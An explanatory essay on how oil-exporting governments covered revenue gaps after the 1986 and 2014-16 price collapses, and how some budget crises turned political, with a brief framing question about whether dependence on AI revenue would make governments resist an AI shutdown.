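# Fiscal and political crises when resource rents suddenly collapse, and what they suggest about an AI shutdown

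## What resource rents are, and how far oil prices fell in 1986 and 2014

Some governments fund most of their spending with income from a single natural resource, usually oil. Wages for teachers and soldiers, subsidies on bread and fuel, and payments on foreign debt then depend on a price the government does not control. The price of oil has fallen by more than half several times, including in 1986 and between 2014 and 2016. Some exporting countries then had a budget crisis, and a few of those went on to have a political crisis. Other governments stayed in office through the same price falls.

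### Rents and the states that live on them

A *resource rent* is the income a resource brings in above the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to pump and ship, including a normal return for the well's investors, and sells for $100, the rent is $80. The producer would keep pumping at any price above $20, so a state can take most of the $80 through royalties, taxes on profits or ownership of the oil company without stopping production.

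Oil from the Persian Gulf shows how large the rent can be. In 1986 the economist M. A. Adelman calculated that the members of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, could greatly expand their output at a price of about $5 a barrel. His calculation appeared in a comment on Dermot Gately's *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (1986), which was written while prices were still near their low. A few months earlier, American refiners had been paying about $27 a barrel for imported crude. By Adelman's figures, more than four-fifths of that price was rent.

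A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work and spending. Martijn Vlaskamp writes in *Pathways to instability* (2025) that such states use the money to fund security forces that deter opposition, and to win consent by providing free public services and a certain standard of living. Both cost about the same whether oil revenue is high or low.

*Revenue dependence* is the share of government revenue that comes from one source. It differs from oil's share of the whole economy, which international comparisons report more often. Vlaskamp puts oil rents in the early 1980s at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and at less than 10% in Cameroon, though all three count as oil-rich. He also distinguishes dependence from abundance, which is the amount of rent per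 inhabitant. A highly dependent country with a great deal of oil and a small population can still have plenty left over to save, while an equally dependent country with a large population may have spent everything by the end of the year.

### Why the rent falls faster than the price

When the price of oil falls, the cost of pumping it mostly stays where it was, and the whole loss comes out of the rent. If the $100 barrel now sells for $50 and still costs $20, the price has halved, but the rent has gone from $80 to $30, a fall of 62.5%. In general:

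percentage fall in rent = percentage fall in price × old price ÷ (old price − cost)

The last part of the formula is a multiplier that grows with the cost of production. A producer with costs of $5 a barrel loses about 53% of the rent when the price drops from $100 to $50. With costs of $60, the rent disappears and every barrel sells at a loss of $10. Kvadsheim explains in *OPEC's fading market power* that this is why producers in high-cost regions shut down first when prices fall, while Saudi Arabia and its neighbours go on making money.

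The multiplier's effect on government revenue depends on how the state takes its share. Revenue from a royalty set as a percentage of the selling price falls in proportion to the price, while revenue from a tax on profits or a national oil company's dividend follows the rent and falls faster. Total rent is rent per barrel times barrels sold, so a country with idle wells can make up part of a price fall by pumping more.

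### From a lower price to a hole in the budget

Two formulas turn a fall in resource income into a fiscal problem. The first gives its size:

share of revenue lost = revenue dependence × fractional fall in resource income

The other shows how long a government has before it must do something painful. A *buffer* is the savings, foreign reserves and room to borrow that can cover the gap for a while.

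months of cover = buffer ÷ monthly gap

If a government gets 60% of its revenue from oil and its oil income falls by half, it loses 30% of its revenue. If revenue was 30% of GDP and the budget was balanced before the fall, the deficit is now 9% of GDP a year, or 0.75% a month. Savings worth 20% of GDP can cover that deficit for about 27 months if the government doesn't cut spending or raise taxes.

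That example assumes that oil *income* falls by 50%. If the oil price halves from $20 a barrel instead, and the state's oil income is the rent, that income falls by 62.5%. The state then loses 37.5% of its revenue, the gap is 11.25% of GDP, and the same savings run out in about 21 months. A finance minister who confused the price with the rent would overestimate how long the savings last by more than five months.

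Even 21 months is probably an overestimate. In a country where oil money pays for much of the construction, trade and public employment, a fall in oil income also reduces ordinary tax revenue. Lenders become wary just when the government wants to borrow, and the foreign reserves that could fill the budget gap also have to pay for imports.

Analysts often summarize a government's fiscal position by its *break-even price*, the oil price at which its budget balances. Suppose the government in the example spends $50 billion a year, raises $20 billion from ordinary taxes and sells 375 million barrels, roughly a million a day. It needs $30 billion from oil, or $80 of rent on each barrel, and with costs of $20 its break-even price is $100. If it cuts spending by a tenth, the break-even price drops to about $87, even though production and costs are unchanged. Break-even prices therefore change with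 political decisions. They tend to rise gradually during a boom, as governments take on wages and subsidies that are hard to withdraw later.

### The collapse of 1985–86

The 1986 fall resulted from the high prices that came before it. Oil prices doubled in 1979–80, around the time of the Iranian revolution, and consumers burned less oil in the following years. According to *Down the Slide* (Baffes, Kose and colleagues, 2015), a World Bank team's comparison of four oil slumps, power stations switched to other fuels, including nuclear power, governments tightened fuel-efficiency standards for cars, and a recession cut demand further. Meanwhile, new oil arrived from Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. Between 1980 and 1982, demand for OPEC's oil fell from 30 million barrels a day to below 20 million.

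OPEC tried to hold the price by selling less, and Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts. It acted as the *swing producer*, the country that raises or lowers its own output to keep the market in balance. According to figures that the economist James Griffin published alongside Gately's study, Saudi output fell from 10.3 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 1980 to 2.5 million in the third quarter of 1985, while other members sold more than their quotas.

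In late 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting its output to support the oil price and began to sell under "netback" contracts, which tied the price of crude to the selling price of the refined products and guaranteed refiners a margin. Refiners therefore had little reason to buy less crude, even if prices fell. By the second quarter of 1986 Saudi output had risen to 4.7 million barrels a day, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had raised theirs too.

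*U.S. Crude Oil Imported Acquisition Cost by Refiners*, a monthly series from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), is the clearest record of what followed. It gives the average price American refiners paid for a barrel of foreign crude, including transport and fees. They paid $27.12 in November 1985, $18.11 in February 1986 and $10.91 in July, a fall of 60% in eight months. Measures that track daily prices fell further and sooner. Baffes and colleagues report a drop of 66% between November 1985 and March 1986.

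The fall in prices hurt some exporters more than others. According to Gately's study, Saudi revenue barely moved, because higher output made up for the lower price, but OPEC's total revenue, adjusted for inflation, dropped to only slightly above its level before 1973. A rough calculation from Griffin's output figures and the refiners' prices shows a similar pattern. Saudi output was worth about $66 million a day in the third quarter of 1985 and about $60 million in the second quarter of 1986, a loss of 9%. Venezuela produced 1.7 million barrels a day in both quarters, and the value of its oil fell by 52%.

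Saudi Arabia had already lost more than four-fifths of its gross oil income before the price collapsed. By the same calculation, its output had been worth about $360 million a day at the end of 1980. The income fell over five years, mostly because the country produced less oil. Venezuela had cut output far less, so much more of its loss came in a few months of 1986.

Gately attributed the whole collapse to the decision by Saudi Arabia and its neighbours to win back market share. Robert Pindyck, who discussed the paper, did not think three million extra barrels a day could have lowered prices so much. He also pointed to a warm North American winter, weak world growth and falling energy use in developing countries, and noted that in December 1985 oil for delivery six months later was already trading at $23 on the futures market. His objection concerns the size of the fall, so the Saudi change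 of policy is still the most likely trigger.

### The collapse of 2014–16

Much of this happened again a generation later. Oil had sold for around $100 a barrel for about four years, which made it profitable to drill for shale oil, long too expensive to extract because it lies in dense rock. Shale wells are cheap to start by industry standards. Baffes and colleagues put the time from the start of development to full extraction at 2.5 to 3 years, compared with decades for a conventional field. American output could therefore grow quickly, and from 2011 on it repeatedly exceeded forecasts.

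Oil prices were already falling when OPEC met in Vienna on 27 November 2014. Its weaker members wanted to cut output, but OPEC kept it at 30 million barrels a day and prices dropped further, as DW's *OPEC leaves oil output stable* (2014) reported that day. Like the Saudis in 1985, OPEC chose to protect its market share and let prices fall.

EIA's *Crude Oil Price Summary* (2016), which continues the refiners' series, shows that imported crude fell from $100.26 a barrel in June 2014 to $44.74 in January 2015. The price rose to $58.89 by June 2015, then fell to $26.61 in February 2016, 73% below its June 2014 level.

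Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on supply. In December 2014, Arezki and Blanchard gave supply the dominant role in *Seven Questions About The Recent Oil Price Slump*. Stocker, Baffes and colleagues reached much the same view with more data in *The 2014-16 oil price collapse in retrospect* (2018), but found that weakening demand also played a substantial part. The main dissent is *Understanding the Decline in the Price of Oil since June 2014* (2016), a statistical study which found that more than half of the fall in the second half of 2014 was predictable by June, five months before the Vienna meeting. If that is right, OPEC's decision got too much of the blame, and exporters had warning that they did not fully use.

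How far oil prices fell, and for how long, mattered more for exporters' budgets than why they fell. Deficits widened across the oil exporters, though generally less where governments depended less on oil revenue, according to the World Bank.

### How long the loss lasts

A government with 27 months of cover can outlast a two-year slump but not a fifteen-year one. The table compares the 1986 and 2014 collapses with the slumps of 2008 and 2020, all in the refiners' series. The yearly averages and the later months come from the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *United States Average Crude Oil Prices*, which compiles the same EIA data. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

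| Slump | Start | Bottom | Fall | Average in the last full year before the slump* | First later year above that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | $27.12 (Nov 1985) | $10.91 (Jul 1986) | 60% in 8 months | $26.99 (1985) | 2000 |
| 2008 | $127.77 (Jul 2008) | $35.59 (Dec 2008) | 72% in 5 months | $67.13 (2007) | 2010 |
| 2014–16 | $100.26 (Jun 2014) | $26.61 (Feb 2016) | 73% in 20 months | $98.03 (2013) | none by 2024 |
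| 2020 | $53.96 (Jan 2020) | $16.74 (Apr 2020) | 69% in 3 months | $57.86 (2019) | 2021 |

*For the first slump, 1985 itself, since nearly all of the fall came in 1986.

The depth of a fall in oil prices is a poor guide to how long it will last. Prices fell further in 2008 than in 1986, and faster in 2020 than in either year, but the 2008 and 2020 slumps were temporary. They came from sudden drops in demand, during a financial crisis and a pandemic, and demand recovered. In 1986 and 2014, the market had gained new producers, who stayed after the price fell. Some governments rightly treated those losses as permanent and cut spending early. Others borrowed and waited, which would have worked well in 2008 but was a mistake in 1986 and 2014.

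They could not easily have known, since even the leading models of the oil market missed the fall. In 1980–81 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford ran ten of these models through twelve scenarios, and none produced a lower price in 2000 than in 1980. The actual price in 2000 was lower even before adjusting for inflation. Gately, who had seen the collapse, still expected the 1985 price to return within one to five years. It did return for a few months in late 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but no full year matched 1985 until 2000. William Nordhaus, another participant in the 1986 discussion, offered a view more useful to a treasury. He thought prices could be anywhere between $5 and $100 by the mid-1990s, and that most published forecasts greatly understated the uncertainty.

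Governments also have political reasons to wait. Gately cites Adelman's argument that many OPEC governments had short time horizons, faced a real risk of losing power and had already committed much or all of their income. Such a government is certain to suffer from cutting spending this year, while the benefit of the savings may go to whoever governs next.

### When the oil stops

All four slumps in the table were *price collapses*, in which exporters could still sell their oil but got less for each barrel. A few could pump more to compensate. In a *supply stop*, the country can no longer produce or sell the resource, whatever the world price, because of a war, a blockade or a closed pipeline.

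A country's resource rents can collapse even as the oil price rises, as happened in Iraq and Kuwait in 1990. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August and the conflict that followed took more than four million barrels a day of their combined output off the market, according to Baffes and colleagues. American refiners paid $16.54 a barrel for imported crude in July and $32.88 in October. Exporters elsewhere had a windfall, but Iraq and Kuwait had lost most of their sales and earned nothing from the higher price on oil they could not sell.

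A complete supply stop cuts off all resource income. The government that depends on resources for 60% of its revenue loses that whole share, which leaves a gap of 18% of GDP a year. Savings of 20% of GDP then last 13 months instead of 27. The government cannot make up the loss by opening spare wells. How long the stop lasts depends on whoever can end the war or reopen the pipeline, and a treasury cannot forecast that any better than it can forecast the oil price.

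The same arithmetic would apply to a government that came to depend on *AI-derived revenue*, meaning taxes and other public income that would not exist without AI companies, their suppliers, their staff's pay and their share prices. An *AI shutdown*, meaning a government order to stop using AI systems rather than a pause in training new ones, would be a halt in supply that the government imposed on itself. How would that affect the government's budget and its hold on power, and would the prospect be enough to make it refuse a shutdown?

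## How governments cover a sudden revenue gap: the record of 2014 to 2016

A government that loses a third of its revenue rarely cuts spending by a third, at least in the first year. It usually starts by spending its savings and borrowing, which hurt nobody right away. If the revenue doesn't come back, it delays paying its bills, cancels building projects, raises fuel prices and eventually limits public pay. Countries differ in when they devalue their currency, introduce new taxes and borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency.

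Most energy exporters in the Middle East and Central Asia kept roughly to this order after 2014. They drew on savings while the price fall was new and cut spending significantly once the fall looked likely to last, according to Sommer, Treviño and Hickey (2016) in *Oil Exporters Learn to Live with Cheaper Oil*. Russia was the large exception, because it let its currency fall almost at once.

Saudi Arabia has the fullest record. The IMF's *Saudi Arabia 2017 Article IV Consultation* (2017), a regular review of the country's economy, gives most of its yearly figures as percentages of GDP. The table converts the yearly figures into dollars.

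| Saudi Arabia, $ billion | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue | 276 | 243 | 119 | 82 |
| Other revenue | 32 | 35 | 44 | 56 |
| Spending | 265 | 304 | 266 | 249 |
| Surplus or deficit | +43 | −26 | −103 | −111 |
| Central bank's net foreign assets, year-end | 717 | 724 | 609 | 529 |

Oil brought in 90% of the government's revenue in 2013, and over the next three years oil revenue fell by 70%. Total revenue fell by 55%. It would have fallen by 63% if revenue from fees, taxes and other sources had not risen.

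### Savings and loans

Savings are the fastest source of money for a government that loses revenue, because its central bank can sell foreign bonds and have dollars within days, without citizens noticing. The Saudi central bank sold more than $245 billion of its reserves between August 2014 and April 2017, or nearly $8 billion a month, according to *Using External Breakeven Prices to Track Vulnerabilities in Oil-Exporting Countries* (Setser and Frank, 2017).

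How long such a fund lasts depends on how much of it the government can spend. At the end of 2016 the Saudi government's deposits at the central bank were worth about 30% of GDP (Alkhareif, Al Rasasi and colleagues, 2017, *Saudi Arabia Selected Issues*). Deficits as large as that year's, 17.2% of GDP, would have emptied them in 21 months if the government had stopped borrowing. The central bank's foreign assets were much larger, at about 82% of GDP, but they had to back the riyal's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and cover the private money leaving the country, which Setser and Frank put at a little over $50 billion a year from 2010 to 2015.

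Borrowing takes longer to arrange, and lenders charge more when a government needs the money badly. Saudi Arabia had paid off most of its debt during the boom. In 2016 it took a $10 billion bank loan in April and sold $17.5 billion of bonds in October, then the largest bond issue by an emerging-market country. Its interest rate was less than two percentage points above the US government's. The loan and the bonds together covered only a quarter of that year's deficit.

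Few exporters could borrow on such terms. *How to Adjust to a Large Fall in Commodity Prices* (Medas, Salins and Danforth, 2016) points out that interest rates for commodity exporters tend to rise as commodity prices fall. The World Economic Forum's *4 ways to manage the commodity rollercoaster* (2015) named Chile, Norway and the Gulf states as the exporters best placed to keep spending, because they had saved during the boom or could borrow more easily. American and European sanctions made it hard for Russia's large companies to borrow abroad at any interest rate.

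Future taxpayers bear most of the cost of government borrowing, but some of it comes sooner. When a government borrows from local banks, they have less to lend to everyone else. Saudi banks ran short of cash in 2016, and the interest rate on loans between them rose sharply. The debt also remains after the slump, which leaves less room to borrow in the next one. In the average energy-exporting developing country, government debt rose from 27% of GDP in 2013 to 50% in 2019, so these governments could borrow much less when prices collapsed in 2020, according to *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (Wheeler, Baffes and colleagues, 2020). A government that can no longer find lenders can turn to *monetary financing*, which covers the deficit with money newly created by the central bank. Venezuela did this until inflation was out of control.

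### Unpaid bills and cancelled projects

Saudi Arabia stopped paying its builders while it still had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve. In late 2015 the authorities deliberately withheld tens of billions of dollars in payments to hold the budget deficit at about 15% of GDP, according to the Gulf Times' *Saudi payment delays weigh on economic recovery*. *Arrears* are bills, wages or debts that a government has not paid on time. They work like an interest-free loan from suppliers who never agreed to lend, and a government can run them up without a vote or an announcement.

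The suppliers passed the cost on to their workers. Saudi Binladin Group, one of the two biggest contractors, shed up to 60,000 of its roughly 200,000 workers, and many workers at its rival Saudi Oger went unpaid for up to a year, Fahy reported in *Year in review*. Oger later closed. Payments to contractors picked up towards the end of 2016, after the government had raised its $17.5 billion from foreign investors, according to Gulf Business. The bonds in effect replaced interest-free borrowing from contractors with debt that carried interest.

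Arrears also distort the reported deficit. The IMF found that Saudi spending in 2016 included bills from 2015 worth 3.3% of GDP, or about $21 billion. Moving those bills back to 2015 raises that year's deficit from 15.8% of GDP to about 19% and lowers the 2016 deficit from 17.2% to about 14%. The official figures therefore show the deficit growing in 2016, when it actually shrank. The finance minister said the government had settled $72 billion of bills by December 2016, but that total probably included ordinary bills from that year.

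By then the Saudi government was also cutting new projects. Its total spending fell by 6.4% in 2016, two years into the price collapse. The IMF attributed this to a sharp drop in investment, which outweighed a rise in the wage bill.

By contrast, the IMF's *Fiscal Policy Responses to the Sharp Decline in Oil Prices*, guidance for the 2020 slump, recommends that governments which can't find the money elsewhere cut non-essential running costs first, because those cuts do less harm to the economy. It accepts that governments with small financial buffers may have to cut investment as well.

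Governments seldom follow this advice, for several reasons. Clerks notice a pay cut the same month, and it needs a decree and a public explanation, whereas a ministry can postpone a planned road that nobody uses yet by not signing a contract. Exporters also have more investment to cut. Sommer and colleagues found that the Gulf countries, Algeria and the Central Asian exporters all spent more on it than other emerging economies. An earlier IMF study, *How to Manage the Commodity Roller Coaster* (2015), found that spending in such countries generally rises in booms and falls in busts.

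In Saudi Arabia most employed citizens worked for the state, while foreigners did many of the lower-paid jobs in private companies. When a contractor laid people off, much of the loss probably fell on foreigners, who had no claim on the Saudi government. That may be the main reason the government could carry on for a year.

The economic cost of lower investment comes later and lasts. Wheeler and colleagues found that three years after the slumps of 1985–86 and 2014–16, total investment in energy-exporting developing countries was still 1.4% below where it would otherwise have been, and consumption was 0.6% below.

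### Subsidies and public pay

Fuel subsidies are easier to cut than wages when oil is cheap. If a government sells petrol at home for the equivalent of $30 a barrel while the world price is $100, it gives up $70 on each barrel. At a world price of $50 it gives up only $20, and ending the subsidy raises pump prices much less. According to Wheeler and colleagues, more than half of energy-exporting developing countries reformed their energy subsidies between mid-2014 and the end of 2016. Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates went furthest and tied local fuel prices to world prices.

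Cutting fuel subsidies saves money as soon as the new price takes effect, but households bear the cost, including poor ones unless the government compensates them. The reform is harder to keep when oil prices recover, because a government that has promised to follow the world price must then raise petrol prices again even though it no longer looks short of money. Angola and Nigeria both let their reforms lapse once oil prices rose. In 2018, energy subsidies still cost energy-exporting developing countries an average of 4% of GDP.

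Public pay is harder to cut because it is part of what citizens get in exchange for leaving politics to their rulers. Sommer and colleagues call the large public payrolls of the Gulf and Algeria a longstanding part of the social contract. The state employed about two-thirds of working Saudis in 2016.

That September the Saudi government cut ministers' salaries by 20% and reduced other public employees' allowances, including those for housing, holidays and sickness. These were the first pay cuts it had imposed on its staff, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* (2017). Seven months later, on 22 April 2017, King Salman restored all the allowances by decree and added a bonus of two months' salary for troops fighting in Yemen. The Oman Observer's *Restored perks may avert recession, help economic reforms* (2017) noted that the government had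 not reversed any other major austerity measure since the budget crisis began.

Saudi officials said they could afford to restore the allowances. The deficit for the first quarter of 2017 was less than half that of a year earlier, and oil had risen from a low of around $28 a barrel to about $52. But the decree came on a weekend when anonymous campaigners had called protests in four cities to demand the return of the allowances, a constitutional monarchy and a halt to the sale of shares in Aramco, the state oil company. Security forces lined the streets of central Riyadh, and Reuters saw no sign that anyone had marched. According to Public Finance Focus' *Saudi Arabia restores civil service perks* (2017), the state news agency said the decree was meant to "comfort" citizens.

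The timing fits both explanations, and both may be true. Money had become easier to find, so the timing does not show that the protest calls forced the king to act. But when the government had a little money to spare, it chose to restore public pay, even though it was still running a deficit that the IMF expected to reach 9.3% of GDP that year and was planning further increases in fuel and water prices. The retreat was incomplete, because other measures from late 2016 to contain the wage bill stayed in force.

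### How a devaluation fills the budget

Oil exporters sell in dollars and pay most wages in local currency. A government can therefore cover a budget gap by letting its currency fall, so that each dollar of oil revenue buys more of it.

The government in the earlier example spends $50 billion a year, raises $20 billion in ordinary taxes and sells 375 million barrels that cost $20 each to produce. Here its currency is the crown, and a dollar buys 10 crowns.

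1. At an oil price of $100, the rent is $30 billion, or 300 billion crowns. Together with 200 billion crowns in taxes, it pays for spending of 500 billion crowns.
2. The price drops to $60. The rent falls to $15 billion, or 150 billion crowns, and the budget is 150 billion crowns short.
3. The government lets the crown fall to 20 to the dollar. The same $15 billion is now worth 300 billion crowns. If all its spending is in crowns, the budget balances again and every teacher gets the usual salary.
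4. Imports now cost twice as many crowns. If they make up 40% of what a teacher's family buys, the family's cost of living rises by 40%, and the same salary buys 29% less.

The break-even price has dropped from $100 to $60, although the government has cut nothing from its budget. The burden has fallen on teachers and everyone else with a fixed income in crowns, who now face higher prices.

Few governments get the full benefit, because they also have dollar bills to pay, such as interest on foreign debt or imported medicine. In general:

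gain in local money = rise in the local price of a dollar × (government's dollar revenue − government's dollar spending)

If $5 billion of the spending in the example is in dollars, the gain is 10 × (15 − 5), or 100 billion crowns, and a third of the gap remains. If public pay makes up half of the budget and the government then raises it by 40% to match prices, the raise uses up the entire gain. Sommer and colleagues similarly warned the Central Asian exporters that the improvement in their budgets would last only if public wages did not rise along with the dollar.

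Devaluation can't help in a supply stop, because dollar revenue falls to zero while some dollar spending continues. The formula then gives a negative result, which means a weaker currency makes the budget gap larger.

Russia is the clearest example of a falling currency covering a revenue gap. In 2014 and 2015 the ruble fell about as much as the oil price, so the government's oil and gas revenue stayed roughly constant in rubles. The budget balance worsened by only about 3% of GDP between 2014 and 2016, compared with nearly 14% in Saudi Arabia. Russian households bore most of the adjustment. Prices rose much faster than wages, living standards fell sharply, and the economy shrank by 3.7%.

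Setser and Frank track this with the *external break-even price*, the oil price at which a country's export earnings cover its imports and other payments abroad. Russia's fell from about $100 a barrel in 2013 to $35 in 2015, mostly because Russians could no longer afford as many foreign goods. Saudi Arabia kept its exchange rate fixed, and its break-even price fell only from $73 in 2014 to $70 in 2015. Cuts in state spending then helped bring it down to about $50 in 2016. Based on these numbers, Setser and Frank judged in 2017 that Russia was better placed than Saudi Arabia to withstand a long slump, even though the Saudis had around $500 billion in reserves.

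Russia may not be typical. In a statistical study of oil exporters' trade, Behar and Fouejieu found little or no link between the exchange rate and the trade balance, and a strong link with government spending, especially in the least diversified economies, such as those of the Gulf. That makes sense for countries that export little except oil and make few of the things they import. Saudi Arabia wouldn't sell more oil if the riyal were cheaper, and its factories couldn't quickly replace imported cars and medicine. A devaluation would still give the treasury more riyals, but it would save fewer dollars than it did in Russia.

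Devaluation can also damage banks and their borrowers. Many borrowers in Central Asia owed dollars but earned local currency, so devaluation made their loans harder to repay. Setser and Frank therefore advise against foreign-currency debt for exporters that spend most of their oil revenue.

### New taxes and the IMF

New taxes raise little money in time to help with a crisis. Saudi oil revenue fell by $161 billion between 2014 and 2016, while non-oil revenue rose by about $21 billion, replacing 13% of the loss. The government had no general sales tax to raise. It scheduled a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production, for January 2018, three and a half years after oil prices began to fall. Non-oil revenue grew by a further 2.3% of GDP between 2016 and 2019, which helped but was far too little to close the 2016 deficit of 17.2% of GDP. Central Asian governments already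 taxed more of their non-oil economies and could start by removing exemptions.

A tax that works doesn't run out, unlike everything else on the list except lasting spending cuts. But consumers and companies have to start paying it when the economy is already weak.

An IMF loan is usually a last resort. It supplies hard currency, such as dollars, which foreign sellers and creditors will accept, and it can reassure other lenders. The IMF normally pays the loan out in instalments and attaches conditions, which often include the subsidy cuts, tax increases or devaluation that the government has been putting off. Citizens then bear much the same costs as they would have without the loan, but the government can share the blame with the IMF. Governments with large savings can avoid borrowing from the IMF, as Saudi Arabia and Russia did.

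### Which exporters came through best

Growth slowed in nearly 70% of oil-exporting developing countries in 2015 and 2016, according to the World Bank. Oil exporters also had to give up imports. The major exporters as a group needed an oil price of $80 a barrel to cover their imports in 2014 but only about $55 in 2016, and Setser and Frank attribute most of the drop to a "brutal" fall in imports.

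The best comparison between countries is by Grigoli, Herman and Swiston (2017). *A Crude Shock* measures how far each country's GDP had fallen below the IMF's autumn 2014 forecasts by 2016. Those forecasts were made just as the price fall was starting. Among the 26 exporters that relied most on oil, the average shortfall was about 8%. In a wider group of 42, it was 10.6% for countries with fixed exchange rates and 3.3% for those with floating rates. Among the 26, the gap between countries with fixed and floating rates was still nearly 6 percentage points after the economists allowed for differences in reserves, debt, past inflation and non-oil exports.

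Larger reserves and lower government debt also helped, though less. A country at the top quarter of the group for reserves did 0.8 percentage points better than one at the bottom quarter. The share of government revenue that came from oil made no measurable difference.

Countries that depended more on oil generally had larger budget gaps, but how much their economies suffered depended on how their governments covered those gaps. Kuwait raised more oil revenue relative to GDP than any of the other 25 countries, yet its economy ended up close to its forecast.

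The next table compares Saudi Arabia and Russia with four other exporters. The ranks are out of the 26 countries, and 1st means the most oil revenue or the largest shortfall.

| Country | Rank by oil revenue as a share of GDP, 2013 | External break-even price, 2014 | Rank by GDP shortfall, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 6th | $73 | 18th |
| Russia | 20th | $84 | 17th |
| Nigeria | 22nd | $107* | 5th |
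| Angola | 8th | $107* | 11th |
| Kazakhstan | 19th | $107* | 12th |
| Azerbaijan | 10th | $54* | 7th |

*Average for the group of high- or low-spending exporters in which Setser and Frank place the country.

Nigeria had the largest shortfall of the six, with GDP more than 15% below forecast, although its oil revenue was the smallest relative to GDP. (A state that collects few taxes of any kind can have low oil revenue relative to GDP and still depend on it.) Nigeria, Angola and Kazakhstan had saved little from the boom because they belonged to the group that spent nearly all its foreign earnings even when oil was above $100. Azerbaijan belonged to the group that had saved about half of its oil earnings in the boom years, but it still had the seventh-largest shortfall. In Grigoli and colleagues' study, differences in reserves, debt, currencies, exports and past inflation explain almost 60%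 of the variation between countries. The rest is unexplained, so exceptions such as Azerbaijan are possible.

Saudi Arabia's inflation-adjusted GDP makes the slump look milder than it felt to Saudis, because it reflects how much oil the country produced but not the fall in the oil price. Oil output grew by 5.3% in 2015 and 3.8% in 2016, which held up total GDP, while growth in the rest of the economy slowed from 4.9% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2016. GDP figures may be similarly misleading for other exporters that raised production during the slump.

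This comparison may also overstate the advantage of floating currencies, since it counts Russia as a success even though its people became markedly poorer. The Gulf states with fixed currencies used savings and loans to spread the loss over more years, and several, including Oman and Bahrain, stayed close to their growth forecasts. A government with a fixed currency but no savings or access to loans has to cut spending as fast as its revenue falls, or stop paying people.

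## How a budget crisis becomes a political crisis: the record after 1986

A government can hide a loss of oil revenue from most citizens for a year or two by spending savings, borrowing and leaving contractors unpaid. Political trouble usually starts when those options run out and the government has to take money from people who can resist, such as officials, soldiers, students and the urban poor. Several oil exporters reached that point around 1986 or in the years after. Others never reached it, or did and kept the same rulers.

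### From a smaller budget to open revolt

The government's own supporters are often the first to lose. *Patronage* means jobs, contracts and payments given in return for political support. In the Republic of the Congo, according to Vlaskamp, President Denis Sassou-Nguesso used government jobs and subsidies to keep politicians and educated people loyal. After the oil price collapsed, he had to accept a World Bank programme that included halving the national budget. Plans to cut student stipends and civil service pay set off protests and strikes. In 1991 the government promised pay rises and jobs for unemployed graduates, although it had almost no money. A national conference that year prepared a new constitution and elections, and Sassou-Nguesso lost power.

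When a government has less to hand out, its allies also start to compete with one another. As Nigeria's oil revenue shrank in the early 1980s, senior officials paid bribes to keep their posts and outmanoeuvre rivals, while junior ones turned to corruption to make up for lower earnings. In 1983 a group of officers used the corruption as a pretext to overthrow the elected government.

The wider public feels the loss through prices and layoffs. Tunisia raised the price of bread under a programme agreed with the IMF and the World Bank, and the food riots of 1984 nearly became a national uprising. In the African exporters that Vlaskamp studied, people who lost public jobs could see that the cuts had mostly spared the political elite. Some powerful insiders also took over state companies as governments privatized them.

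Soldiers and rivals may then decide the leader is weak enough to challenge. In January 1987 members of Ecuador's air force held President León Febres Cordero for 11 hours and demanded the release of a general who had led a revolt the year before. Febres Cordero signed an amnesty for the general. Ten months later Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, declared the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, unfit to govern and took his place.

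Governments often saw this coming and put off the cuts, so they ended up making them later, with more debt to service.

### Twenty-nine oil exporters in the 1980s

Vlaskamp studied why the oil slump of the 1980s shook some exporters and barely affected others. He chose 29 countries, in most of which oil averaged at least 10% of GDP or 20% of exports between 1980 and 1985. He then answered five yes-or-no questions about each country.

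- **Did it have little oil income per head but depend heavily on oil?** Generally yes if oil income was below $2,000 per person and oil exports were worth more than 10% of GDP. Eighteen countries qualified.
- **Did politics run on patronage?** Yes if the country scored above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, in Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a data set based on the judgments of some 4,000 country experts. Five qualified.
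- **Did the state provide broad public services?** Yes if it scored above 1 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, which measures how far social and infrastructure spending is meant for everyone. Seven qualified. The bar is low, because a score of 1 describes a country where most of this spending still goes to favoured groups.
- **Was it politically free?** Yes if Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed it as "free". Five qualified.
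- **Did it become less stable than at the start of the decade, partly because of falling oil income?** He judged this from each country's history, looking for political violence, serious unrest, coups and abrupt changes to institutions. Eleven qualified.

His method, *qualitative comparative analysis*, groups countries with the same answers and looks for combinations of answers for which nearly every country became unstable. It can detect a factor that matters only when another one is present, whereas an ordinary statistical study estimates how much each factor adds on average.

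| Oil income and dependence | Political condition | Unstable partly because of oil | Stable, or unstable for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income per head, high dependence | Heavy patronage | Cameroon, Congo, Mexico, Nigeria | none |
| | Broad public services | Algeria, Soviet Union, Tunisia | Iran |
| | Political freedom | Ecuador, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela | none |
| | None of the three | Gabon | Angola, Bahrain, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Malaysia |
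| All other countries | At least one of the three | none | China, Norway, Peru, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| | None of the three | none | Albania, Kuwait, Libya, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Syria |

All 11 countries that became unstable had low oil income per head and high dependence on oil. Of the 18 countries with that combination, 11 also had one of the political conditions, and 10 of those became unstable, compared with one of the other seven.

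Vlaskamp gives a different reason for each condition. Leaders who relied on patronage avoided reform because they feared their own backers. Where the state provided broad services, leaders feared the public, and either borrowed until they could borrow no more or cut spending and faced protests. In free countries, people could organize against austerity, and governments had less power to stop them.

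### Problems with the pattern

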